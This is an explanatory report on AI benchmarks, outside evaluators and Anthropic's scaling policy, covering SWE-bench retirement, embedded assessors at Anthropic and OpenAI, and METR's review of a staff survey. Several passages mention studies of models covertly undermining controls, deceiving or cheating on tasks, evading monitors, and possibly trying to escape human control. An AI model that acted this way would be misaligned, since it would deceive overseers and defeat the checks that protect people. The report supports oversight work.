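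Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. The most common was AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, followed by GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. AIME 2025 appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, and the fifteenth most common test appeared in only 16%.

Developers also disagreed about what the tests were for. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under "reasoning", and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

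More and more of the people who write the tests work in industry:

| Benchmarks | Authors in industry | Authors in academia |
|---|---|---|
| All in the sample | 43.9% | 39.0% |
| All, published in 2025 | 49.3% | 33.0% |
| Used by Western developers | 52.3% | 38.2% |
| Used by Western developers, published in 2025 | 64.5% | 27.9% |

Developers helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. The trend towards industry may be weaker than it appears in the table. This is because the sample includes older tests only if people still used them in 2025, while the newer ones include some that a company wrote for a single launch and that may be out of use by 2027.

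Baack and colleagues think developers choose tests to tell a story of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They read the papers behind the five most popular tests of general knowledge. Two of these, MMMU and MMLU-Pro, refer explicitly to "levels of AGI", the third of which is a system that outperforms 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A third test, Humanity's Last Exam, was nearly called "Humanity's Last Stand". All five tests focus heavily on science and mathematics, and none of the papers clearly defines the difference between knowledge and reasoning, which weakens the tests' construct validity.

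The link to AGI is well documented for the papers but less so for the companies. Baack and colleagues did not interview anyone who chose the tests for an announcement, and a marketing team might pick Humanity's Last Exam simply because the model did well on it. The paper introducing that test also warns that a high score would not by itself show general intelligence. GPQA Diamond was created for a different purpose, to provide hard questions for research into how people can check answers they cannot verify on their own.

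None of the 231 benchmarks measured social bias or resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a text. Developers usually report such tests in system cards, which the study left out, so they may still have run them.

### How developers can be alike and still differ

This fragmentation contradicts DiMaggio and Powell less than it seems to, because the 63.2% figure overstates how different the developers are. It gives an obscure test the same weight as one that everybody uses. Suppose eleven developers each report the same ten tests and add ten of their own. Of the 120 tests in total, 110, or 92%, are each reported by only one developer, yet any two developers share half their tests.

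The real lists overlapped, though less than that. Of the announcements, 74.5% featured at least one of the five popular tests of general knowledge. Some of the rest were presumably for models that produce images or audio, which a science exam can't usefully test.

The developers were most alike in publishing scores at all, which they did for 112 of the 139 releases. Meyer and Rowan's argument about legitimacy would predict this. A table of benchmark results makes a developer look rigorous to most readers, whichever tests it contains. Once such a table is expected, competition gives each developer a reason to include some tests on which its own model leads.

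The study covers only one year, so it can't show whether developers are growing more alike, which is what isomorphism means. Repeating the count for 2026 would help. Someone comparing two models from different companies may find only a few tests that both companies have reported, and those are often the oldest and easiest. Lotfi and colleagues consider the leading benchmarks largely saturated by mid-2026, and note that the usual response is to create more.

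### Tests that companies keep to themselves

Announcements also leave out much of the testing that companies rely on. In September 2024, Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States, of whom eight worked in research, eight in product and three in policy. All three groups used benchmarks to compare models. In research, a better score was enough to call a model better. People in product and policy wanted to know whether the model was good enough to use, and most of them didn't think they could judge that from a public score.

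Low scores mattered more than high ones. One research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project, and another interviewee described late nights spent finding out why a score had dropped. But a software developer said they had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to, because of a benchmark.

Several interviewees had therefore built their own tests. One measured safety against their company's own policy, which no public test could cover. Another kept their test data secret and made sure that model suppliers wouldn't train on it. A third worked at a company that checked its models' output only by hand, because the changes it cared about were too subtle for automated tests. Speech recognition, the task DARPA chose for its first contest, was unusually well suited to public benchmarks. People who worked on it were happier with them, because the share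 of words a system gets wrong is close to what its users care about.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, spoke to five people who had created safety benchmarks on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language, four of whom worked in industry at the time. They hoped their benchmarks would let outsiders compare models and hold developers to account. But for their own companies' safety decisions, they relied on red teaming, records of real use and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. One suspected that companies publicise safety benchmarks mainly for public relations.

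They also had little idea who used their work. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether any developer had adopted it and lost the incentive to improve it. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark after publishing it. That person assumed models would soon be trained on any published question, and gave each dataset an estimated expiry date.

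Samples of 19 and five can show that a practice exists and why people follow it, but not how common it is. Even if five randomly chosen benchmark creators all gave the same answer, the share of all creators who would give it could easily be far below 100%. If that share were 55%, all five would still give that answer about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Instead of sampling at random, both teams recruited through professional contacts and social media, which probably favours people with complaints.

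Still, the two studies approached the question from opposite ends, more than a year apart, and found much the same thing, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that some companies publish one set of tests and make decisions with another. It is not known how many do this, or whether their private tests are any better, since outsiders rarely see them.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Public benchmarks become less useful over time, and someone has to notice when this happens. The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Each task starts from a real bug report for one of 12 open-source software projects. The model is given the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and nothing else has broken.

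The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, included some tasks that were impossible to solve as written. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, three engineers to a task, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) links this work to the company's safety framework, which treated unaided software engineering as a key part of its "Medium" risk level for autonomous models, so the test mattered to safety as well as to sales. In 2025 it was the seventh most popular benchmark in Baack and colleagues' sample, and the fourth most popular among models whose developers keep the weights private.

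Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were at fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had failed to solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail.

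About 82 of the 500 tasks have these faults, so a model with no inside knowledge would have struggled to score much above 84%. The record was already close to that.

Some models could draw on information that the tasks did not provide. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning referred to release notes that described the missing detail. Models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce parts of the official solutions, and Google's needed only a task's identification number to do so. The tasks came from public code that many developers use to train their models, so a rising score could reflect better programming or just better recall.

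OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Leading models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro too, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the recommendation. If broken tasks were impossible to pass, no model could have scored much above 70%, so models must have passed some of them. This was partly because some hidden tests were so lax that they accepted incomplete fixes.

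OpenAI did not name a third standard. It called for new benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically for testing models, and in February it had promised to invest in tests it keeps private. Private tests would deal with the leaks, but outsiders would find it harder to catch the kind of mistakes OpenAI found in the public tests.

OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it is not a neutral judge of when one should be retired. But it published its examples, and they implicated its own model as well as its rivals', which makes its findings easier to believe. No other body was responsible for deciding when to retire a benchmark. Li and colleagues note that AI has no agreed rules for doing so, whereas software libraries come with version numbers and warnings when they go out of date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks itself, labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench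 Verified* page but still lists it.

Criticism from outsiders may achieve less. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it had checked in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. In Baack and colleagues' sample, more than 60% of that year's mentions of the exam came after the report. Developers didn't drop the exam, but this doesn't prove that they ignored the criticism, because the exam was new in 2025 and its use would probably have grown anyway.

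### Picking a test

Suppose a hospital wants a model that drafts letters explaining test results to patients. It can use a standard benchmark at almost no cost, because developers have already published their scores. The hospital might use those scores to cut thirty candidates to five, since a low score is a better reason to reject a model than a high score is to accept one, but the scores won't identify the best letter writer. A well-known test is also the easiest to defend to the hospital's board.

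A newer, harder benchmark makes sense if the leading models all score near the top of the old one. The new benchmark's answers have also had less time to leak into training data. But fewer developers will have reported results on it, and fewer people will have checked it for mistakes.

The hospital could also write its own test. Nurses might choose 200 old letters with the names removed, list what each one had to explain, and grade the models' attempts. This comes closest to the real task, and the hospital can keep the answers from the developers. But it takes up the nurses' time, and no other hospital can check the result. A trial with real patients would take even longer, but it could show whether people understand the letters, which the nurses can only guess.

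These options work well in sequence. The hospital can use the public scores to make a shortlist, use the private test to choose from it, and run a small trial before committing. A developer's safety team might start with private tests instead, because it is looking for faults in its own product, and add one shared benchmark so that outsiders can compare the product with others.

Somebody should read a benchmark's questions before an organisation relies on it. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a random sample of ten will include at least one broken task 97% of the time. Recognising that a task is broken is harder. OpenAI had five engineers look at each suspect task in SWE-bench Pro. A hospital that can't spare five engineers could at least ask a nurse to answer ten of the questions and compare those answers with the official ones.

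## Choosing who runs the test, and on what terms

A developer testing its own model has a reason to want it to pass, because a bad result may delay the launch, whereas a hospital comparing five chatbots has no reason to favour any of them. But the developer's staff know the model best and can test it at any point in its training. Outsiders have less to lose from a bad result, but they usually see only what the developer agrees to show them.

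| Tester | Who pays | What the tester may see | Who may block publication | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | The developer | Potentially everything | The developer | Well informed, but outsiders have to take its word |
| A paid outside firm | Usually the developer | Whatever the contract allows | Often the developer | A second opinion, from a firm that may want the next contract |
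| A nonprofit with negotiated access | Mostly donors, sometimes with free computing from the developer | Whatever it can negotiate | Sometimes the developer, which may instead have only a right to redact | No fee to lose, but it could lose its access |
| Staff embedded in the company | The developer or the testers' own employer | Up to roughly what an employee sees, often less | Varies with the agreement | Better evidence, but closer ties to the people under review |
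| A government institute | Taxpayers | Whatever the law or an agreement allows | The government, and sometimes the developer | No product to sell, but ministers may have their own reasons to want a result |

Embedded staff work inside the company but have an outside employer, so embedding can be combined with almost any of the other outside arrangements. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is embedding staff from METR, a nonprofit, and from Accenture, a large consulting firm that Anthropic pays.

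### Who looks for which harms

The choice of tester also affects which harms anyone looks for. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared 186 reports that developers published at a model's release with 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. The comparison covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content.

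Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. An outsider can ask a chatbot for career advice under a hundred names and compare the answers, but cannot measure how much electricity the training used or what the data workers earned. Only developers can report those facts with authority. In interviews, developers indicated that they gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped sell the product or a rule required them.

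The difference in rigour is probably smaller than it looks. Reuel and colleagues mostly limited outside studies to peer-reviewed papers, but they counted developers' blog posts and press releases. Developers may also have run tests they never published. The study also left out joint reports by developers and evaluators such as METR, because those cover other subjects, such as biological weapons. The study is good evidence that outside testing alone won't reveal a model's electricity use, but it doesn't show who is better at testing for dangerous abilities.

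### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest causal evidence on how to appoint and pay testers comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required these plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

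Working with the regulator, the economists randomly moved 233 plants to a new system and left 240 on the old one. Under the new system, the economists assigned auditors at random, so plants had no say in who audited them. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Engineers then remeasured the same pollutants at a random sample of the plants, so auditors knew that somebody might check their figures. In the second year, auditors could also earn more by reporting accurately.

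Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases. Re-measurement put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as would happen if they had invented numbers to make plants pass.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so it is hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest individuals. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties because the regulator reserved those for extreme violations.

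The experiment changed the assignment, the payment and the checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A company that copied only the central fund might get a much smaller effect.

Still, the conflict of interest is much the same in AI. A firm that tests a model for its developer may hope for another contract, even if nobody asks it to change a number. A central fund would help. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better when it announced that it would pay Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company plans to invest at least 1 billion dollars over five years, so Accenture has a lot to lose by falling out with Anthropic.

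Repeating a measurement should be easier in AI than it was in Gujarat, where the original smoke was gone by the time an engineer returned to a plant. A second team can run the same questions on a stored copy of the same model, though it would need access to that copy and would have to allow for some random variation in the answers.

Random assignment is harder to copy in AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, but only a few companies build the most advanced models and only a few groups can test them, so an evaluator would soon be assigned the same company again. Developers also have more secrets to protect from rivals than a dye works does, and may object to a tester they didn't choose.

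The biggest difference is what happens after the report. Gujarat had a legal limit, an agreed way to measure pollution and a regulator that could punish a plant. An honest report about an AI model may change nothing if no rule defines which results are unacceptable. The trial is therefore good evidence that paying testers independently and checking their work at random make them more honest, but weaker evidence that honest testing would make developers behave better.

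### From approval to redaction

The terms for outside evaluators changed considerably in the year to December 2026. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) quotes parts of the company's contracts. Testers could use their work for non-commercial research, but needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Outputs from unreleased models counted as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offered all its outside assessors compensation, either money or free use of its models, though some declined. No payment depended on the result, so assessors had no direct financial incentive to please the company, but they could still want to please it in the hope of being invited back.

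In spring 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's Risk Report in which the company argued there was very little risk of its model causing a catastrophe by automating research. The appendix to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* sets out the terms. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could redact sensitive information. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR reported no redactions and said it hoped to do without the veto in future.

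Anthropic evidently didn't use its veto to suppress criticism. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate, particularly a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and a draft review in April. It then published two reviews, one of the report as METR had received it and one that allowed for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

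A veto can mislead readers even if companies rarely use it. If outsiders write ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and companies quietly block two of the critical ones, readers see eight reviews, 75% of them favourable, when the true share is 60%. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people could have asked what had happened if no review appeared.

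METR ran another pilot in February and March 2026 on different terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, no company had the right to approve the public report, but each could leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its own non-public information. Readers therefore can't rule out that a fifth company took part and then left.

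METR acknowledged that its dependence on good working relationships with companies affected the design of the pilot and how readily it contested redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. Any careful reviewer might do that, but one who didn't need the company to grant access again might have investigated some of those claims further.

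### Embedded at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun this work. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company gave the six METR staff equipment and workspace.

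Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but it can't veto METR's conclusions. Boero (2026) makes this the central point of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

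METR reported no redactions in the spring, even though Anthropic could have stopped the whole review. By the autumn Anthropic no longer had that power, yet METR reported heavy redactions. That doesn't mean the terms got worse, because METR had by then seen far more, including more that a rival would like to know. The amount of redaction is a poor measure of an evaluator's freedom, although readers of the autumn report did have to take more on trust.

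METR also used its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Embedded at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

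One of the assessors, the nonprofit research group Transluce, similarly states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce will spend six weeks from early December checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. Its staff can see a handful of models, including at least one internal model, as well as selected tests and many records of earlier runs. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

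Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the individual staff. Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to OpenAI's requests to redact non-public information. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access or redactions.

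Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, has six people inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

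An engineer might, for example, mention that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it may discourage employees from speaking, because a request for confirmation could reveal who had talked.

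The other two assessors have different jobs. METR is to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Goodfire is to examine the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz likens Goodfire's role to contract work. He welcomes the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

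### The case against relying on outsiders

Critics of outside testing have long complained that testers see too little, since they often got only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that a model might do harm inside the company months before the public can use it, and that the danger may depend as much on the company's monitors and procedures as on the model. Apollo proposes giving outsiders more access. It hopes to do this work itself, so it isn't a neutral judge, but a test shortly before release clearly can't prevent harm that a model has already done inside the company.

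Outsiders can also help without running the tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know whether someone could retrain it to be dangerous in biology or hacking. Few outsiders had the equipment to test this, so OpenAI did it itself and invited outside assessors to review the methods and results. Their advice changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected others. This approach makes good use of the developer's knowledge, but reviewers may also overlook experiments the developer never thought of running.

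Closeness is a harder problem, because better access tends to make it worse. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as having a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

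It would be hard to find testers who understand the most advanced models and know nobody who builds them. Companies and evaluators can at least disclose these ties, and OpenAI's protocols for its pilot cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence of independence, but they aren't conclusive, because both reviews accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. METR may well have been right to accept it, but a reviewer who was too friendly could have written much the same thing.

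Gyges has a stronger argument about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Evaluators who depend on a company's consent can mainly threaten to tell the public what they weren't allowed to see. Apollo has already done this. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. The public now knows about the limits but may not get answers to those questions.

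Even unlimited access wouldn't be enough if nobody knew how to measure the risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers outside evaluation valuable but thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and training may only have taught models to do well on the usual tests. An honest AI evaluator could therefore still not know the answer, unlike Gujarat's auditors, who knew how to measure soot but had a reason to lie about it. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that others can use it to develop better standards, which is difficult when a company redacts most of what the evaluators found useful.

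Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute. One claim in its OpenAI pilot is that models have not tried to undermine controls during internal use. One clear case in the logs would refute this, but confirming it is much harder because an evaluator who finds nothing has to know whether the logs are complete and whether the monitors would have caught an attempt.

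## Setting a threshold, and revising it when a model reaches it

A report from an honest tester with full access can still change nothing if nobody decided beforehand which results would call for action. The developer should decide this in a safety framework by naming a danger, such as a chatbot that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, choosing tests that could rule that danger out, setting a capability threshold, and stating what will happen if a model reaches it.

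Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The first policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model became able to do something dangerous, Anthropic would have to move up to the next level or stop.

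Most tests in a framework can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but not that it has one. A model that can't answer textbook questions about growing viruses almost certainly can't guide an amateur through the whole process, but a model that can answer them may still be little use in a laboratory. Anthropic (2026), explaining why it later rewrote its policy, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low or that it was high. Slower studies didn't settle the matter, because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The same was true of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

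### Safeguards before proof

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer confidently rule this out. It applied its stronger ASL-3 safeguards anyway. These included tighter security against theft of the model and classifiers, which are programs that scan questions and answers and block dangerous ones.

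This was a sensible way to handle an unclear result, and Anthropic later wrote that, acting alone, it had been able to apply ASL-3 at reasonable cost. To see why the cost matters, suppose that a dangerous model without safeguards would do 1 billion dollars of harm, and that safeguards costing 20 million dollars would prevent all of it. The safeguards are worth buying if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%. If the only effective response is a pause that costs 500 million dollars, the chance has to exceed 50%. A company that thought there was a 10% chance its model was dangerous would buy the safeguards but would not pause.

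Earlier that month, Anthropic had also revised its policy (version 2.2) so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That is plausible, but it is hard for outsiders to judge compliance when a company redefines a safeguard just before applying it.

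Anthropic had also adjusted the policy earlier. Anthropic (2026), a running record of changes to the policy, lists several ways the company fell short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The first policy had also required a buffer, so that tests would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective computing power away from danger, but tests in one subject weren't designed to show whether a model was that far away. Anthropic responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six and dropping the fixed buffer, saying that nobody could yet predict with confidence how large it should be. The changes had respectable reasons, and they also made the policy easier to comply with.

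### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026 Anthropic was having similar trouble with tests of whether models could do AI research. It worried that a model with this ability could speed up AI progress so much that every other danger would arrive before people were ready. Since March 2025 its policy had included a threshold for models that could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

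Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a test that measured how much the model could speed up a computation. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work, and the model reached 427-fold with an experimental set-up. A test that stops at 40 hours of expert work can't show whether a model could do a research job for a year.

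Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools and software around it. Eleven people chose "unlikely". Anthropic followed up by direct message with the five who chose another answer, and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then stated in its Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models, that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

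METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that this was inaccurate, because one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. That may be true, but it doesn't mean the person answered "unlikely". METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence.

The wording of the options was a more serious problem. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 49%. In the invented example, cheap safeguards become worthwhile at 2%, and this survey couldn't have shown whether the chance was above or below that.

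METR also thought the survey might nudge staff towards reassuring answers. The survey's title named the safety level at stake, and its opening line said that Anthropic would use their answers to rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

Contacting only the worried respondents could add to the bias. Suppose that four of the 16 believe the model is close to the threshold and 12 don't, and that a quarter of each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. Six people then appear worried, three of them by mistake. Following up with those six corrects the three mistakes but misses the one worried person who ticked "unlikely", so the final count is three instead of four. Following up with all 16 would have found that person. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it had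 received only summaries of the conversations.

Apart from its concerns about the survey, METR objected that even if Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully replace a researcher, a model might run all the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the overall direction, and that this alone could greatly speed up progress. Anthropic also used AI research as an early warning for automated research in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but needed an explicit argument.

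METR still accepted the report's conclusion, largely because of its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original Risk Report. The months of public use came after Anthropic decided to release the model, so Anthropic made that decision without the best evidence that release was safe.

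Anthropic had been fairly open about the weakness. On 10 February it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached the threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. As another precaution, which took little effort, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

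### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

In a randomised trial in 2025, METR found that programmers misjudged how AI affected their speed. The 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

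Those programmers overrated AI. If Anthropic's staff do the same, their doubts about Claude Opus 4.6 are more reassuring than they seem. But the trial tested tools from early 2025, and a follow-up that METR described in early 2026 suggests that developers were probably working faster with AI by then. METR couldn't measure the speedup reliably because some developers declined to take part or held back certain tasks to avoid working without AI. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most.

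So nobody can correct a staff survey by subtracting a fixed amount for enthusiasm. Anthropic's survey also required staff to predict what a new model could do after three months of improvements, which is harder than judging whether a tool had saved time on a finished task. METR was especially sceptical that people could make this prediction about a model they had barely used.

METR recommended that the survey use neutral wording, include more people, and let them give any percentage, or at least offer an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)". It also wanted Anthropic to report how long each person had used the model. Even a well-designed survey would show only what staff believe, so METR suggested also tracking measures that might change earlier, such as spending on AI research and how efficiently new algorithms use computing power.

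### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February, two weeks after announcing that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Until then it had presented the policy, most recently in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), as a "public commitment" not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that language and separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved the most demanding measures, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, into the second group.

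Anthropic also replaced the threshold for an entry-level researcher with a single, higher threshold for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. It kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards and promised a Risk Report every three to six months. It also promised a public list of nonbinding safety goals on which it would grade itself.

Anthropic defends the change mainly by pointing to competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also says its thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it expected, which made it hard to persuade governments or rivals to act. Some of the old goals may have been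 impossible for any company to meet. A study by the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund also argue that a company has a reason not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold if crossing it would trigger a pause. That incentive could distort evidence like the survey of 16 staff, whether or not it did in this case.

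Critics think Anthropic loosened its promise to pause just as keeping it was about to become difficult. A commitment to pause is useful mainly because it still applies when pausing hurts the company. Williams and Freund argue that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and gives other companies an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also point out that a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and might have prompted governments to solve the competition problem. A report in which the company calls the risk too high and then justifies going ahead wouldn't have the same effect.

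But the promise had always allowed exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version, from October 2024, also let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund, who prefer an honest policy to a strict one that nobody follows, were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

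### Would stopping alone reduce the risk?

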